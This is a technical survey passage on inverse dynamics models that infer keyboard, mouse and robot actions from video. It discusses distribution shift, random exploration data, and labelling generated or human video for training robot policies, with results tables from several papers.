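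More video helped when the labels were good enough. Lu and colleagues' agent scored 9.3% with no video, 13.3% with half the video and 15.7% with all of it. For Qwen2.5-VL, Song and colleagues report 3.3% with 10,000 tutorials, 4.9% with 25,000 and 13.0% with the full set. Neither set of scores had levelled off, so labelling errors had not yet stopped progress. But Standard Intelligence had far more video than either group, and its typing results still improved more slowly on that video than on contractors' logs.

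Ground-truth data can correct some of what a policy learns from bad labels. Lu and colleagues trained on noisy video labels first and clean human demonstrations afterwards. Baker and colleagues' largest model likewise outperformed the smaller ones only after training on contractors' recordings. In this order, the videos give the policy a wide range of examples, and a smaller set of accurate recordings can correct errors in the actions it covers.

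Lu and colleagues also used another benchmark, AgentNetBench, to measure how often their agent chose the right action at individual steps. Adding video to the human demonstrations raised the agent's success on clicks from 67% to 77%, on right-clicks from 21% to 42% and on drags from 15% to 26%. The gain on drags suggests that even unreliable labels can help with an action the agent performs badly. Typing improved by only about one percentage point, although the agent was already much better at typing than at dragging.

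The agent's success at recognising that a task was finished fell from 59% to 24%. People in tutorials seldom mark that moment with an input, and the labels from the 39,000 videos included no action for it. Later training on human demonstrations did not restore the skill, and more video labelled in the same way would still contain no examples of when to stop.

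## What happens when the video differs from the labelled data?

An IDM usually learns from one group of people and then labels video of another. Suppose a company trains one on contractors who play a shooting game at its default settings, then applies it to a streamer's videos. The streamer uses new textures, plays at three times the default mouse sensitivity, and jumps almost constantly, which the contractors seldom did. Each difference is a distribution shift that disturbs a different part of the inference.

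### Appearance, controls and habits

The formula for an ideal IDM multiplies the probability that an action has the observed effect, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, by the probability that the person chooses it, $\pi(a \mid s)$.

| Shift | In the streamer's videos | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | New textures | How a state looks in a frame, $p(o \mid s)$ |
| Controls | A more sensitive mouse | The effect of an action, $p(s' \mid s, a)$ |
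| Habits | Constant jumping | The choice of action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ |

New textures don't change either factor of the formula, since a jump still lifts the character by the same amount. But an IDM receives frames instead of states, and a network trained on the old textures may infer the wrong state from the new ones, then apply a correct rule for inferring the action to that wrong state.

A change in the controls makes the rule itself wrong. If the view turns by $g$ degrees per unit of mouse movement, a movement $a$ turns it by $ga$ degrees. An IDM that learned at sensitivity $g_0$ will infer

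$$\hat a = \frac{g a}{g_0}$$

so tripling the sensitivity makes every label three times too large. A sharper picture would not help, because a short movement at high sensitivity and a long one at low sensitivity turn the view identically. Key bindings have the same problem. If the streamer jumps with a side button on the mouse instead of the spacebar, the video looks no different.

A change in habits matters most when the frames are ambiguous, as they were for the player facing a wall. It can also cause errors when the frames are clear, because a trained network only approximates the formula and does so best for transitions like those in its training data. If the contractors seldom jumped, the network may label jumps badly even when the video shows them clearly. Chu and colleagues warn that an inverse model's errors accumulate at the edges of the training distribution, where accurate labels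 matter most for training a world model.

### When only the picture changes

Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, measured how much a video can be degraded before a model can no longer infer the actions in it. They studied encoders, which are networks that turn frames into lists of numbers for other models to use. For each encoder, they trained a small network to infer a simulated robot's actions from the encoder's output on clean video. They then tested both networks, without retraining either, on video with added noise, altered colours or blur.

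They tested each encoder as its developers released it ("frozen") and again after further training to predict actions from consecutive frames. The table gives $R^2$ on clean video and on video with the most harmful of seven kinds of damage.

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, worst | After inverse-dynamics training, clean | After inverse-dynamics training, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (internet video) | 0.40 | −4.66 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
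| V-JEPA 2.1, a smaller version | 0.44 | −5.36 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| VideoMAE (internet video) | 0.46 | −2.54 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Web-DINO (still images) | −0.01 | −4.19 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| DIFF (video of the same robot tasks) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

A model with an $R^2$ of zero predicts no better than always guessing the average action. At −4.66, its squared error is 5.66 times that of guessing the average, so blurring the video turned a moderately useful model into one much worse than that guess. Inverse-dynamics training made V-JEPA 2 far more robust, but two other video encoders still lost nearly all their accuracy under heavy noise. DIFF, which was trained from scratch on video of these robot tasks, lost relatively little accuracy even when frozen.

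To check that the actions mattered, Yeom and colleagues repeated the training with actions shuffled between transitions of the same task. Across 26 tasks that the encoders had not trained on, V-JEPA 2's $R^2$ was higher with correctly paired actions than with shuffled ones, by 0.84 on clean video and 0.66 on the most damaged video. For Web-DINO, the gain was 0.10 on clean video and disappeared on damaged video.

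The figures in the table come from only four of those 26 tasks. Over all 26, frozen V-JEPA 2 scored about zero even on clean video, so a change of task alone can lower the score as much as moderately degrading the video. A fixed setting can also make a labeller look better than it is. After inverse-dynamics training, the encoders pretrained on still images scored only 0.16 and 0.17 on the four tasks, but 0.77 and 0.81 on CALVIN, a benchmark with four unchanging tabletop scenes. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model could use the appearance of a single CALVIN frame as a proxy for motion. A model that relied on this would probably fail if someone moved the table.

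An IDM can't become robust just by ignoring small details. In *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, the IDM failed when researchers retouched the cracks in a tree trunk, but the same sensitivity to detail let it tell walking from sprinting, which look almost the same.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Vidar*, had their IDM ignore parts of the picture instead. One network, $U$, marks the pixels to keep, and another, $R$, infers the action from what remains:

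$$m = U(x), \qquad \hat a = R\big(\mathrm{round}(m) \odot x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the frame, and multiplying by the rounded mask sets the discarded pixels to zero. The training loss includes a penalty for every pixel kept, so the mask shrinks towards the robot's arms without anyone outlining them.

Trained on 20 minutes of demonstrations on a two-armed robot, an ordinary IDM got 99.9% of its training examples right but only 24.3% of the test examples. The mask raised the test figure to 49.0%. When the robot carried out actions that the IDM inferred from generated videos, the mask raised task success from 22.2% to 55.6% with unfamiliar backgrounds, and from 59.1% to 68.2% with familiar tasks and backgrounds. The larger gain with unfamiliar backgrounds is consistent with the background causing many of the ordinary IDM's errors. But about half of the test predictions were still wrong with the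 mask, so the background was not the only problem.

### One labeller for many games

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to cover these differences by training a single IDM on many games. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games and applications, and the IDM learned from a 259-hour set covering 20 of the games. The researchers started from InternVL3-1B, a general image-and-text model with about a billion parameters, and spent only about $800 on computing. Their "Generalist-IDM" outputs each key or mouse event with a time attached, so it doesn't have to label moments when nothing happens.

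The model processes a video in order and can see frames slightly later than the event it is predicting. Choi and colleagues varied this look-ahead and averaged the results over six games. Correlation here measures whether the predicted mouse movements rise and fall with the real ones, regardless of their overall size.

| Look-ahead | Keyboard accuracy | Mouse correlation, horizontal | Mouse correlation, vertical |
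|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| 50 ms | 0.492 | 0.803 | 0.734 |
| 100 ms | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| 150 ms | 0.767 | 0.891 | 0.818 |
| 200 ms | 0.740 | 0.893 | 0.837 |

Without seeing later frames, the model's mouse predictions are almost useless. Adding one later frame (50 ms) fixes most of the problem, because the view turns as soon as the mouse moves. Predicting key presses takes at least two later frames, perhaps because a character takes time to start moving.

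The delay between an input and its effect varies between games. In Minecraft, allowing for a delay of 150 ms instead of 100 ms raised keyboard accuracy from 61.0% to 74.1%, while in Core Keeper it made almost no difference. Choi and colleagues used 100 ms for every game, which may be too short for games that respond slowly.

These accuracy figures are not comparable with Baker and colleagues' 90.6%. Choi and colleagues divide time into 50 ms intervals and score only those in which the log records a key event or the model predicts one, so correct predictions of no key event don't count towards accuracy. A keypress that the model places one interval late counts as two errors.

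On six games from the training set, the generalist did better than specialist IDMs that had each trained on one game.

| Game | Keyboard accuracy, specialist | Keyboard accuracy, generalist | Horizontal mouse correlation, specialist | Horizontal mouse correlation, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brotato | 28.8% | 86.4% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Stardew Valley | 69.4% | 74.4% | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Core Keeper | 69.4% | 70.0% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
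| Apex Legends | 67.5% | 76.6% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| GTA V | 58.1% | 69.8% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Minecraft | 53.5% | 61.0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Other games evidently help a model learn what a keypress or a turn looks like. The generalist was less successful at judging how far the mouse had moved. The scale of its estimates was further off than the specialist's in 7 of 12 comparisons, counting horizontal and vertical movement separately. This is to be expected when a model learns from games with different mouse sensitivities.

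### Two unfamiliar games

Choi and colleagues then tested the generalist on two games outside its training set, including Battlefield 6, a 3D shooter similar to several of the training games. They also tried giving the model a short prefix of video with its true actions, and fine-tuning it on the new game.

| Labeller | Keyboard accuracy | Horizontal mouse correlation | Mouse scale wrong by a factor of (horizontal, vertical) |
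|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on Battlefield 6 | 62.4% | 0.57 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Generalist, no Battlefield 6 data | 47.8% | 0.57 | 3.13, 3.56 |
| Generalist with a labelled prefix | 52.6% | 0.57 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Generalist fine-tuned on Battlefield 6 | 58.6% | 0.55 | 1.06, 1.04 |

(The paper's prose gives the generalist a keyboard accuracy of 63% and describes it as matching the specialist. Its table does not support this.)

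The mouse results separate the effect of a shift in appearance from that of a shift in controls. The generalist followed the direction and timing of mouse movements as well as the specialist did, although it had never seen the game's graphics. But its movements were off in size by a factor of more than three. The published ratio is always 1 or more, so it doesn't show whether the movements were too large or too small.

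The prefix corrected the scale almost completely, although it covered less than half a second of play (2,048 tokens, at more than 256 tokens per frame and 20 frames per second). The model's window moves with the video, so the true actions soon drop out of it. After that, the model presumably stays at the right scale by continuing from its own earlier predictions.

Keyboard accuracy improved much less. The prefix closed about a third of the gap to the specialist, and fine-tuning closed about three quarters. One number, the sensitivity, accounts for every mouse movement, but half a second of play contains too few keypresses to show what most keys do.

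The other unfamiliar game was Ogu and the Secret Forest, a 2D adventure played only with the keyboard. The generalist got 27.8% of the scored keyboard events right, against 11.7% for a specialist trained on the game. Neither a prefix (28.0%) nor fine-tuning (26.9%) helped.

These numbers don't directly apply to the released version, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*. Its developers trained it on 267 hours from 29 games, so its training data may include games that were new to the model in the paper.

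### What the labels did for robot policies

Choi and colleagues used the generalist to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video. The videos showed the same 20 games it had trained on, so the graphics were mostly familiar, but the players and their settings were new. Because the videos had no input logs, the model had no prefix of true actions to set the mouse scale for each player, and nobody could measure the labels' accuracy.

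The researchers then tested whether learning to play games first helps a model learn to control robots. They trained one model on the human recordings, and another on the YouTube labels and then the same recordings. Both models then learned the robot tasks from demonstrations.

| Success rate on | No game training | Human recordings | YouTube labels, then human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated manipulation) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
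| Meta-World (simulated manipulation) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Picking up a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| CANVAS (simulated navigation) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The inferred labels lowered performance on LIBERO and raised it on CANVAS. Choi and colleagues say this is because manipulation depends on precise human supervision, while navigation depends more on high-level planning, which benefits from a larger and more varied dataset. Errors in mouse scale would fit this account, because a model can still learn where to go, but not how far to reach, from movement labels that have the right direction and the wrong size.

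However, Meta-World and the real arm also test manipulation, and the inferred labels made almost no difference there. Each LIBERO figure comes from a single training run, so some of the drop could be due to chance. The researchers say the mixed results need further investigation.

### The same task from a new starting position

An IDM can fail even when the graphics, controls and task all stay the same. *IRIS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on the ten longer LIBERO tasks, also called LIBERO-Long. Its system gives an IDM a picture of what the scene should look like a few steps later (a visual subgoal), and the IDM supplies the robot's actions. When such a system fails, it is hard to tell whether the picture or the IDM caused the failure.

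Zhang and colleagues replaced the generated pictures with real frames from successful demonstrations. They trained the IDM on 30 of the 50 demonstrations of each task and tested it on all 50. The other 20 started with the objects in different positions. The IDM succeeded on 76.7% of the runs from familiar positions but only 19.5% of those from new ones, even though the real frames showed exactly what should happen next.

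They then repeated the experiment with an IDM first trained on random exploration, in which the robot takes random actions and records the results. The success rate rose to 87.7% for familiar positions and 56.5% for new ones.

Real frames follow a fixed timetable, so if the arm falls behind, the next frame shows a position it can no longer reach in time. The researchers therefore also tested subgoals that a video model generated from the robot's current view.

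| Subgoals | IDM first trained on random exploration | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | No | 76.7% | 19.5% |
| Real frames | Yes | 87.7% | 56.5% |
| Generated | No | 67.3% | 38.0% |
| Generated | Yes | 86.3% | 73.0% |

Generated subgoals nearly doubled the ordinary IDM's success from new positions, so the fixed timetable explains part of the original gap. A gap of 29.3 percentage points remained, and random exploration reduced it to 13.3 points. The video model had trained on all 50 demonstrations, including those withheld from the IDM, so these experiments test only whether the IDM copes with new positions.

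Success rates also make the IDM's wrong predictions look more frequent than they are, because one early mistake can ruin a whole attempt. When labelling finished video, a wrong label would not affect what happens next, but the IDM would still have to label unfamiliar transitions.

Degrading the image did less harm than new positions. On another set of LIBERO tasks, Zhang and colleagues added noise or blur to the generated subgoals. Moderate noise lowered success by at most 7.0 points and a slight blur by 9.2, but the strongest noise caused a sharp drop. They point out that these tests do not cover subgoals in which an object moves incorrectly. In one task, the video model showed a bowl rising before the gripper had closed on it. The IDM followed this impossible plan, and the robot succeeded in 31% of attempts.

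### Random actions as training data

Like the "play" data used for *ForceWAM*, random exploration can train an IDM without anyone demonstrating a task. It also removes habits from the formula. If the robot chooses equally often among all its actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the same for each and cancels:

$$h^*(a \mid s, s') = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_b p(s' \mid s, b)}$$

When the labelled actions are chosen at random, the ideal prediction depends only on what each action does. Actions that would otherwise be rare also get as many examples as common ones, which is why keeping random data in the training set stopped moves from disappearing in the mazes used by Monteiro and colleagues.

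In *AnyPos*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of data with human demonstrations on a real two-armed robot. Random joint angles often made the arms collide and left much of the robot's reachable space unexplored, so they chose random hand positions spread evenly over that space and used another model to find safe joint angles. The robot collected 610,000 examples in about 10 hours without supervision, while people took about 16 hours to collect 33,000.

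An IDM trained on exploration data and one trained on human data were about equally accurate on recordings of new tasks, at 57.1% and 57.8%. Each IDM then inferred the actions in a video of a person operating the robot, and the robot carried them out. The robot succeeded 92.6% of the time with the exploration-trained IDM's actions and 59.3% of the time with the other's.

The accuracy measure counts only whether a prediction falls within a strict limit, so the IDM trained on human data may have missed by a wider margin. Tan and colleagues also note that only a few moments in a task require high precision. Part of the advantage may come from having 18 times as many examples, because the experiment does not separate the effect of their number from that of their greater variety.

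Exploration helps most when demonstrations are scarce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the success rate by 64.7 points with 2% of LIBERO's demonstrations (one per task), by 38.0 points with 10%, and by only 2.7 points with all of them. Some of the benefit carries over to other scenes. When each had 10% of the demonstrations, an IDM with exploration data from only the LIBERO-Long scenes did 31.0 points better on the three other sets of tasks than one without exploration data. Here too, the exploration data was much larger than the demonstration data (1.92 million transitions against 339,000), and the researchers did not compare it with an equal amount of extra demonstrations.

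Random actions rarely lead to complicated states. A robot moving at random may never pick up a mug, and someone pressing random keys in a spreadsheet is unlikely to build a chart. *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (2016) describes a compromise in which the robot follows its current policy with some random noise added. There must be enough noise that the IDM doesn't learn very slowly, but not so much that the robot strays from the states that matter for the task. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest guiding exploration towards rare kinds of contact.

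### Which shifts does broader training data cure?

Broader training data can help most with changes in appearance, because the frames still contain the evidence for the action. The generalist's mouse correlation in Battlefield 6 shows that this approach can work for a game with new graphics. Its poor result on Ogu shows that training on 20 games is not enough for every visual style, although Ogu may also have had unfamiliar controls. Masks and inverse-dynamics training can reduce how much variety the data needs, but neither made a model fully robust to changes in appearance.

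Broader data can't reveal a particular player's controls when the video doesn't show them. Write $g$ for the player's settings and $c$ for whatever else the IDM knows about the recording. The effect of an action is then an average over the possible settings:

$$p(s' \mid s, a, c) = \sum_g p(s' \mid s, a, g)\, p(g \mid c)$$

Training on many games teaches the model which settings exist and what each one does, and can help it guess a game's usual settings from how the game looks. The model can determine the streamer's actual settings only if $c$ contains evidence of them, such as a labelled prefix or a view of the settings menu. Random exploration doesn't solve this either, since it shows the effects of actions at the explorer's settings, not the streamer's. Changing the camera angle alters how the same action looks, so Tan and colleagues have to collect new exploration data for every new angle,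 as well as for every new robot.

When the players in the video have different habits from those in the labelled data, the remedy depends on why the labels are wrong. If the IDM has seen too few transitions of a certain kind, more varied players or random exploration can supply them, as *IRIS* found with new starting positions. If several actions fit the same frames, as in the wall example, more data only changes which one the IDM guesses. Random exploration removes the demonstrators' habits from that guess, but fine-tuning on demonstrations afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues do, brings them back.

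Choi and colleagues' recordings cover many games, but only 14 people made them, following standard prompts for navigation, combat and managing resources. An IDM trained on them therefore learns from far more variety in graphics and controls than in how people play.

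## Do inferred actions hold up on robots?

A robot label is a list of numbers that are nearly always slightly off, whereas a keypress label is either right or wrong. How much the error matters depends on the task. A gripper that closes 5 mm too far to the left may still pick up a sponge, but it will probably miss a door key. Small errors also grow along an arm. If the label for the shoulder joint is wrong by one degree, a hand 60 cm away ends up about 10 mm from its target.

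A command also differs from the motion that follows it. Robot commands are often target positions, which the joints take time to reach. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, which describes the RoboTryOn system, reports a measured delay of four time steps, or 0.2 seconds, between the commands and the recorded joint positions. A hand moving at 25 cm per second covers 5 cm in that time. A labeller that only measured the arm's pose in each frame would therefore lag well behind the real commands. An IDM trained on logged commands can learn to allow for the delay.

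Contact forces are harder to recover. Suppose the controller of a robot finger works like a spring, with a force proportional to the distance between the target position $x^*$ and the actual position $x$:

$$F = k(x^* - x)$$

If $k$ is 0.4 newtons per millimetre, a target 5 mm beyond the surface of a rigid cup produces a squeeze of 2 newtons, and a target 10 mm beyond it produces 4 newtons. The finger stops at the surface in both cases, so the images are identical. A label based on the visible position would produce no squeeze, and the cup would slip. An IDM trained on commands can supply the squeeze typical of its training data, but that may be too weak for a full bottle.

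The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that actions estimated from video are typically too inaccurate for fine-grained tasks. It adds that IDMs need a lot of data to cover the actions a robot can take and generalise poorly beyond that data.

### The action taken and the action that reproduces it

Many robot projects label video of something other than the robot that will learn from it. *Learning Navigation Subroutines from Egocentric Videos* (Kumar, Gupta and Malik, 2019) trained a simulated robot to move around buildings using first-person video from expert navigators. The robot could step forward 40 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stay put. The navigators were also simulated, but they took steps of 30, 60 or 90 cm and turned 20 to 40 degrees.

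The IDM learned from 45,000 random steps and could output only "left", "right" or "forward". When a navigator moved 60 cm, the correct label was "forward", although the robot's own forward step is 40 cm. Kumar and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the label to be the action the robot should take to get from one frame to the next, regardless of what the navigator had done.

This can be called the reproducing action. Write $\mathcal{A}_L$ for the actions available to the learner, $f_L(s,a)$ for the state that results when the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $d$ for a measure of how different two states are. The reproducing action is then

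$$\hat a = \arg\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_L} d\big(f_L(s,a),\, s'\big)$$

The demonstrator, who took the action, may have a different set of actions from the learner. The inferred action matches the one the demonstrator took when both have the same body and controls and only one action could have caused the change.

The robot action that best reproduces an observed movement may still be a poor match. If a navigator makes three 20-degree turns and each is labelled as a 30-degree turn, a robot that replays the labels turns 90 degrees instead of 60. A policy that receives a new picture after every step can stop turning earlier. In unfamiliar buildings, the short-range policies that Kumar and colleagues trained on these labels took the robot about twice as far from its starting point as the best hand-written rule did, and 12% of their forward moves ended in a collision, compared with 72% for that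 rule.

A label for the action actually taken can be checked against a log, while a label for an action that would reproduce the same change has to be tested by carrying out the action. Only the second test is possible for much robot training data, because a video of a person cooking has no log of robot commands, and nobody performed the actions in a generated video. But passing that test doesn't establish what the demonstrator did. A robot might reproduce the movement of a box by pushing it with a closed gripper when the person in the video had dragged it with two fingers.

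### Labelling generated robot video

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, used generated video to reduce the number of demonstrations a robot needs. They fine-tuned a video model on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control (teleoperation). They then gave the model a starting picture and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and it generated a video of the robot doing the task. An IDM labelled the video with actions, and they trained a policy on the labelled video.

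The IDM takes two frames and predicts the sequence of commands between them, then moves forward one step and repeats. By default, it learned from the same recordings as the video model. Jang and colleagues gave it neither the instruction nor the robot's joint positions, so that it would learn only how the robot moves.

One study compared IDM labels with latent actions on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. A separate model produced the latent actions by encoding the change between each frame and the one a second later. The policies were trained on generated videos together with 720, 2,400 or 7,200 real demonstrations, and the IDM was trained on the same number of demonstrations. Both kinds of label improved the policies at all three sizes, by similar amounts. Success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generated videos, which reached 333 times the number of demonstrations.

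In this comparison, the two kinds of label were about equally useful alongside real demonstrations. This doesn't mean they were equally accurate, because a latent action is not a motor command and can't be judged as one. Jang and colleagues used IDM labels in their other experiments because a policy can learn from them without any real demonstrations. In simulation, a policy trained on IDM labels without real demonstrations succeeded 20.6% of the time.

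On real robots, generated videos helped in every group of tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Success without generated video | Success with generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, a few real demonstrations per task | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm, a few real demonstrations per task | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100, a low-cost arm, a few real demonstrations per task | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |
| GR1, new behaviours in a familiar setting | 14 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
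| GR1, tasks in new settings | 13 | 0% | 28.5% |

In the last two rows, the only real recordings showed the humanoid picking things up and putting them down. The policy learned each new behaviour from 50 generated videos. The robot scored 95% at watering flowers and 90% at hitting a keyboard, but only 15% at lighting a candle and 10% at closing a lunchbox. The robot trained without generated video scored above zero on behaviours it had never learned because some tasks gave partial credit.

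These scores don't separate the video model's errors from the IDM's. If the lunchbox stayed open, the video may have shown an impossible movement, the IDM may have mislabelled a good one, or the policy may have learned badly from correct labels. Jang and colleagues found that video models that followed instructions and physics better led to better policies, but they don't report a matching test of the IDM on the new behaviours, which were as unfamiliar to it as to the video model.

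Newer systems add information about touch. *VeriTouch* describes a system called TACO that finds moments in real runs when the robot is close to failing. It then generates short video clips of a recovery, along with touch readings, and an inverse model labels the actions in them. TACO also checks that the robot could perform the movement and that the touch readings are plausible. The readings give the labeller evidence about contact that ordinary video lacks, but they are predictions, so a wrong one could lead to a wrong label.

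### Turning a video plan into commands

An IDM can also turn a video model's plan into commands while the robot is in use, as Yilun Du and colleagues did in 2023 with their UniPi system.

If the system plans only once, it is said to run open loop, and nothing corrects the IDM's errors. Suppose a gripper has to move 100 mm and the IDM underestimates every movement by 20%. The gripper stops 20 mm short and closes on air. A closed-loop system takes a new picture and makes a new plan, which covers the remaining 20 mm. The IDM underestimates that movement too, but now the gripper is only 4 mm short, and after a third plan it is 0.8 mm short. After $k$ plans, the remaining distance is

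$$d_k = 0.2^k \times 100 \text{ mm}$$

The IDM is as inaccurate as before, but each new picture shows the error it has just made.

A stored label gets no such correction, because the IDM computes it once, from a video in which the gripper reaches the cup. The dataset then pairs a 100 mm movement with an 80 mm command. A robot that replays the labels in order will miss by 20 mm every time. A policy trained on them can observe the scene again and may recover, but only if its training data shows what to do from the position it has reached.

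Replanning can't correct an error until it shows in the picture. A grip that is slightly too weak, for example, goes uncorrected until the object starts to slip. Replanning also takes time. Vidar, a system for two-armed robots by Feng and colleagues, needed about 25 seconds on eight large GPUs to generate 7.5 seconds of video. They therefore ran it open loop, without replanning as the robot moved. They generated three candidate videos and had GPT-4o choose the best one before the robot started.

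With one plan per attempt, Vidar completed 60.0% of attempts across 50 simulated tasks in tidy scenes like those in its training data. In randomised scenes, it completed 14.5%. The drop could come from worse videos, worse labels or both.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Vidar on 232 demonstrations, about three per task, and report that on a real robot it outperformed their own version of UniPi by 40% and a method called VPP by 58%. But their UniPi's video model was not trained on the roughly 750,000 recordings of other robots used to train Vidar's, and its IDM lacked the mask that hides irrelevant parts of the picture. The 40% is therefore the combined effect of a better video model and a better IDM.

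The previous section's mask experiment isolates the labeller's effect, because the mask is part of the IDM. The mask helped most with unfamiliar backgrounds, so the ordinary IDM must have caused many of the failures there. VPP did poorly even though it runs closed loop, so frequent replanning evidently didn't make up for bad predictions. VPP generates actions from a video model's internal features after a single step of noise removal, and Feng and colleagues attribute its failures to the resulting noise.

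Zhang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing replanning directly. Subgoals generated from the robot's current view worked better from new positions than a fixed recording did, though the video model had trained on those positions. *EVA* (2026) also runs its IDM closed loop on real robots.

A single plan can be enough when the task is narrow. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the desired path of an object instead of a written instruction. The video model receives a clip showing only the object moving along that path, and fills in a robot that moves it that way. An IDM then converts the finished clip into a full sequence of commands.

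The researchers tested this on a simulated task in which a robot takes a mug out of a coffee machine and puts it on a table. The robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, more often than three standard imitation-learning methods trained on the same 100 demonstrations. The video model had no examples of this task, but the IDM had trained on those 100 demonstrations, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the IDM would cope with an unfamiliar task. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 68% to 99%. They did not test this use of the model on a real robot.

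Alzayer and colleagues' other experiments show a kind of video-model error that no labeller can fix. When the video model predicted the outcome of a robot's actions, its videos showed success more often than the simulator did. For a planning experiment, they used another model to judge the videos, with instructions to watch for objects that move when the gripper is only close to them, keep moving after the gripper lets go, or jump to where they should be. If a generated mug slides across the table beside an open gripper, an IDM can infer the arm's movement perfectly, but a real robot making that movement won't move the mug.

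### Learning from video of people

Video of people is far more plentiful than video of robots, but an IDM trained on a robot has no human hands in its training data. Kim, Wu and Finn (2023), in *Giving Robots a Hand*, avoided this problem by hiding the hand. They mounted the same camera on a person's forearm and on a robot arm, then blacked out the top 36% of every image. The rest of the image showed the scene in front of the hand or gripper, which looks much the same for both.

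The IDMs learned from four sets of "play" data, each about 40 minutes to three hours long, which a person recorded by steering the robot. The labels can be inferred even with the gripper hidden, because the rest of the picture moves when the arm does. If an object drifts to the right, the arm is moving left. When the gripper grasps an object, the object stops moving relative to the camera, and its neighbours shrink as the arm lifts.

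In settings that the robot demonstrations did not cover, adding the labelled human videos raised average success from 5% to 64%. On longer tasks that the robot had never seen completed, such as stacking a cube after learning only to grasp it, success rose from 0% to 59%. However, the robot grasped a cube on a green plate in only 20% of attempts. The researchers also warn that the method may fail for objects under about 1.5 cm, because the mask can hide them.

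Kim and colleagues also tried using an image generator to make the human hand look like a gripper. This did worse than the mask, with average success of 38% in new settings and 13% on longer tasks. The IDM labelled some visual errors in the generated images as rotations that the person had not made, and the robot then twisted its gripper too far. In the one task where the robot could rotate its gripper, packing toys into a box, success was 15% with the generated images and 60% with the mask. Some of the harm may have come from the distorted images themselves, because the policy also trained on them.

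Image and video generators have improved much since then. RoboTryOn (November 2026) uses them to replace a person's arms and hands in a video with a robot's. An image model converts a few key frames, a video model fills in the movement between them using a skeleton of the person's hand as a guide, and an IDM labels the finished video. The IDM takes frames one second apart and predicts 20 steps of commands, with 28 numbers per step for one robot and 66 for another. It was trained on less than nine hours of recordings of three robots.

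The IDM located the wrist less accurately than a separate program that reconstructs the person's hand in 3D. RoboTryOn therefore keeps the IDM's finger positions and wrist angle but takes the wrist's location from the reconstruction. It then uses inverse kinematics to calculate new arm joint angles that put the hand in that place.

The researchers checked the labels by replaying them in a simulated copy of each scene, with no policy or corrections along the way. They compared the labels with those from retargeting, an older method that maps the person's hand pose directly onto the robot's hand and needs no generated video. Each task had 22 attempts.

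| Labels | Bottle | Box | Ball | All 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeted from the person's hand | 14 | 7 | 2 | 34.8% |
| IDM | 14 | 16 | 12 | 63.6% |
| IDM with corrected wrist position | 17 | 14 | 15 | 69.7% |

Retargeting usually brought the robot's hand close to the object but failed to grasp it securely, because a robot hand has a different shape from a human hand and the reconstruction is imprecise. Retargeting copies what the person's hand did, while the IDM infers what the robot's hand would have to do to hold the object as the video shows. Some developers still use retargeting. The system in *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) treats retargeted commands as pseudo-labels and filters them together with the generated videos before training.

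The wrist correction led to only four more successes in 66 attempts, and two fewer on the box task. Its effect on policies trained with the labels was much larger. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and tested the resulting policies on a real robot, on four tasks with teleoperated demonstrations and seven with only human video.

| System | What the change affects | Tasks with robot demonstrations | Tasks with only human video |
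|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| No wrist correction | Labels | 65.2% | 48.0% |
| Key frames converted independently | Video | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| Only the first key frame | Video | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| No hand skeleton | Video | 42.0% | 21.4% |

The second row compares better and worse labels for the same video. Without robot demonstrations, worse wrist positions lowered performance by 25 percentage points. The researchers add that many movements in these tasks were unlike those in the IDM's training data. However, the correction uses the original human video, so it may fix both the IDM's errors and errors that arise when the generated hand has drifted.

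The last two rows show that a bad video can be even more harmful. In one video made with only the first key frame, a coffee pot turned into a box partway through. Even if an IDM labelled the hand's movement correctly, the policy would still learn to handle the wrong object.

On the seven tasks with only human video, the complete system raised average success from 3.1% to 73.0% on one robot and from 1.0% to 46.9% on the other. The first robot scored 60.7% at opening an air fryer, putting in a toy apple and closing the door, but the second scored 0%, even though the test gave half credit for each hand. When the researchers repeated the training with a different policy model, the average on the four tasks with demonstrations rose, but success at picking up a doll fell from 100% to 57.1%.

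Converted videos were also less effective than real demonstrations as training data. With 50 examples per task, policies trained only on converted videos succeeded 35.7% of the time, against 47.3% for policies trained on teleoperation. With 100 converted videos per task, the success rate rose to 51.8%. Those videos still took only about a third as long to collect as the teleoperated demonstrations, because a person can record demonstrations much faster without a robot.

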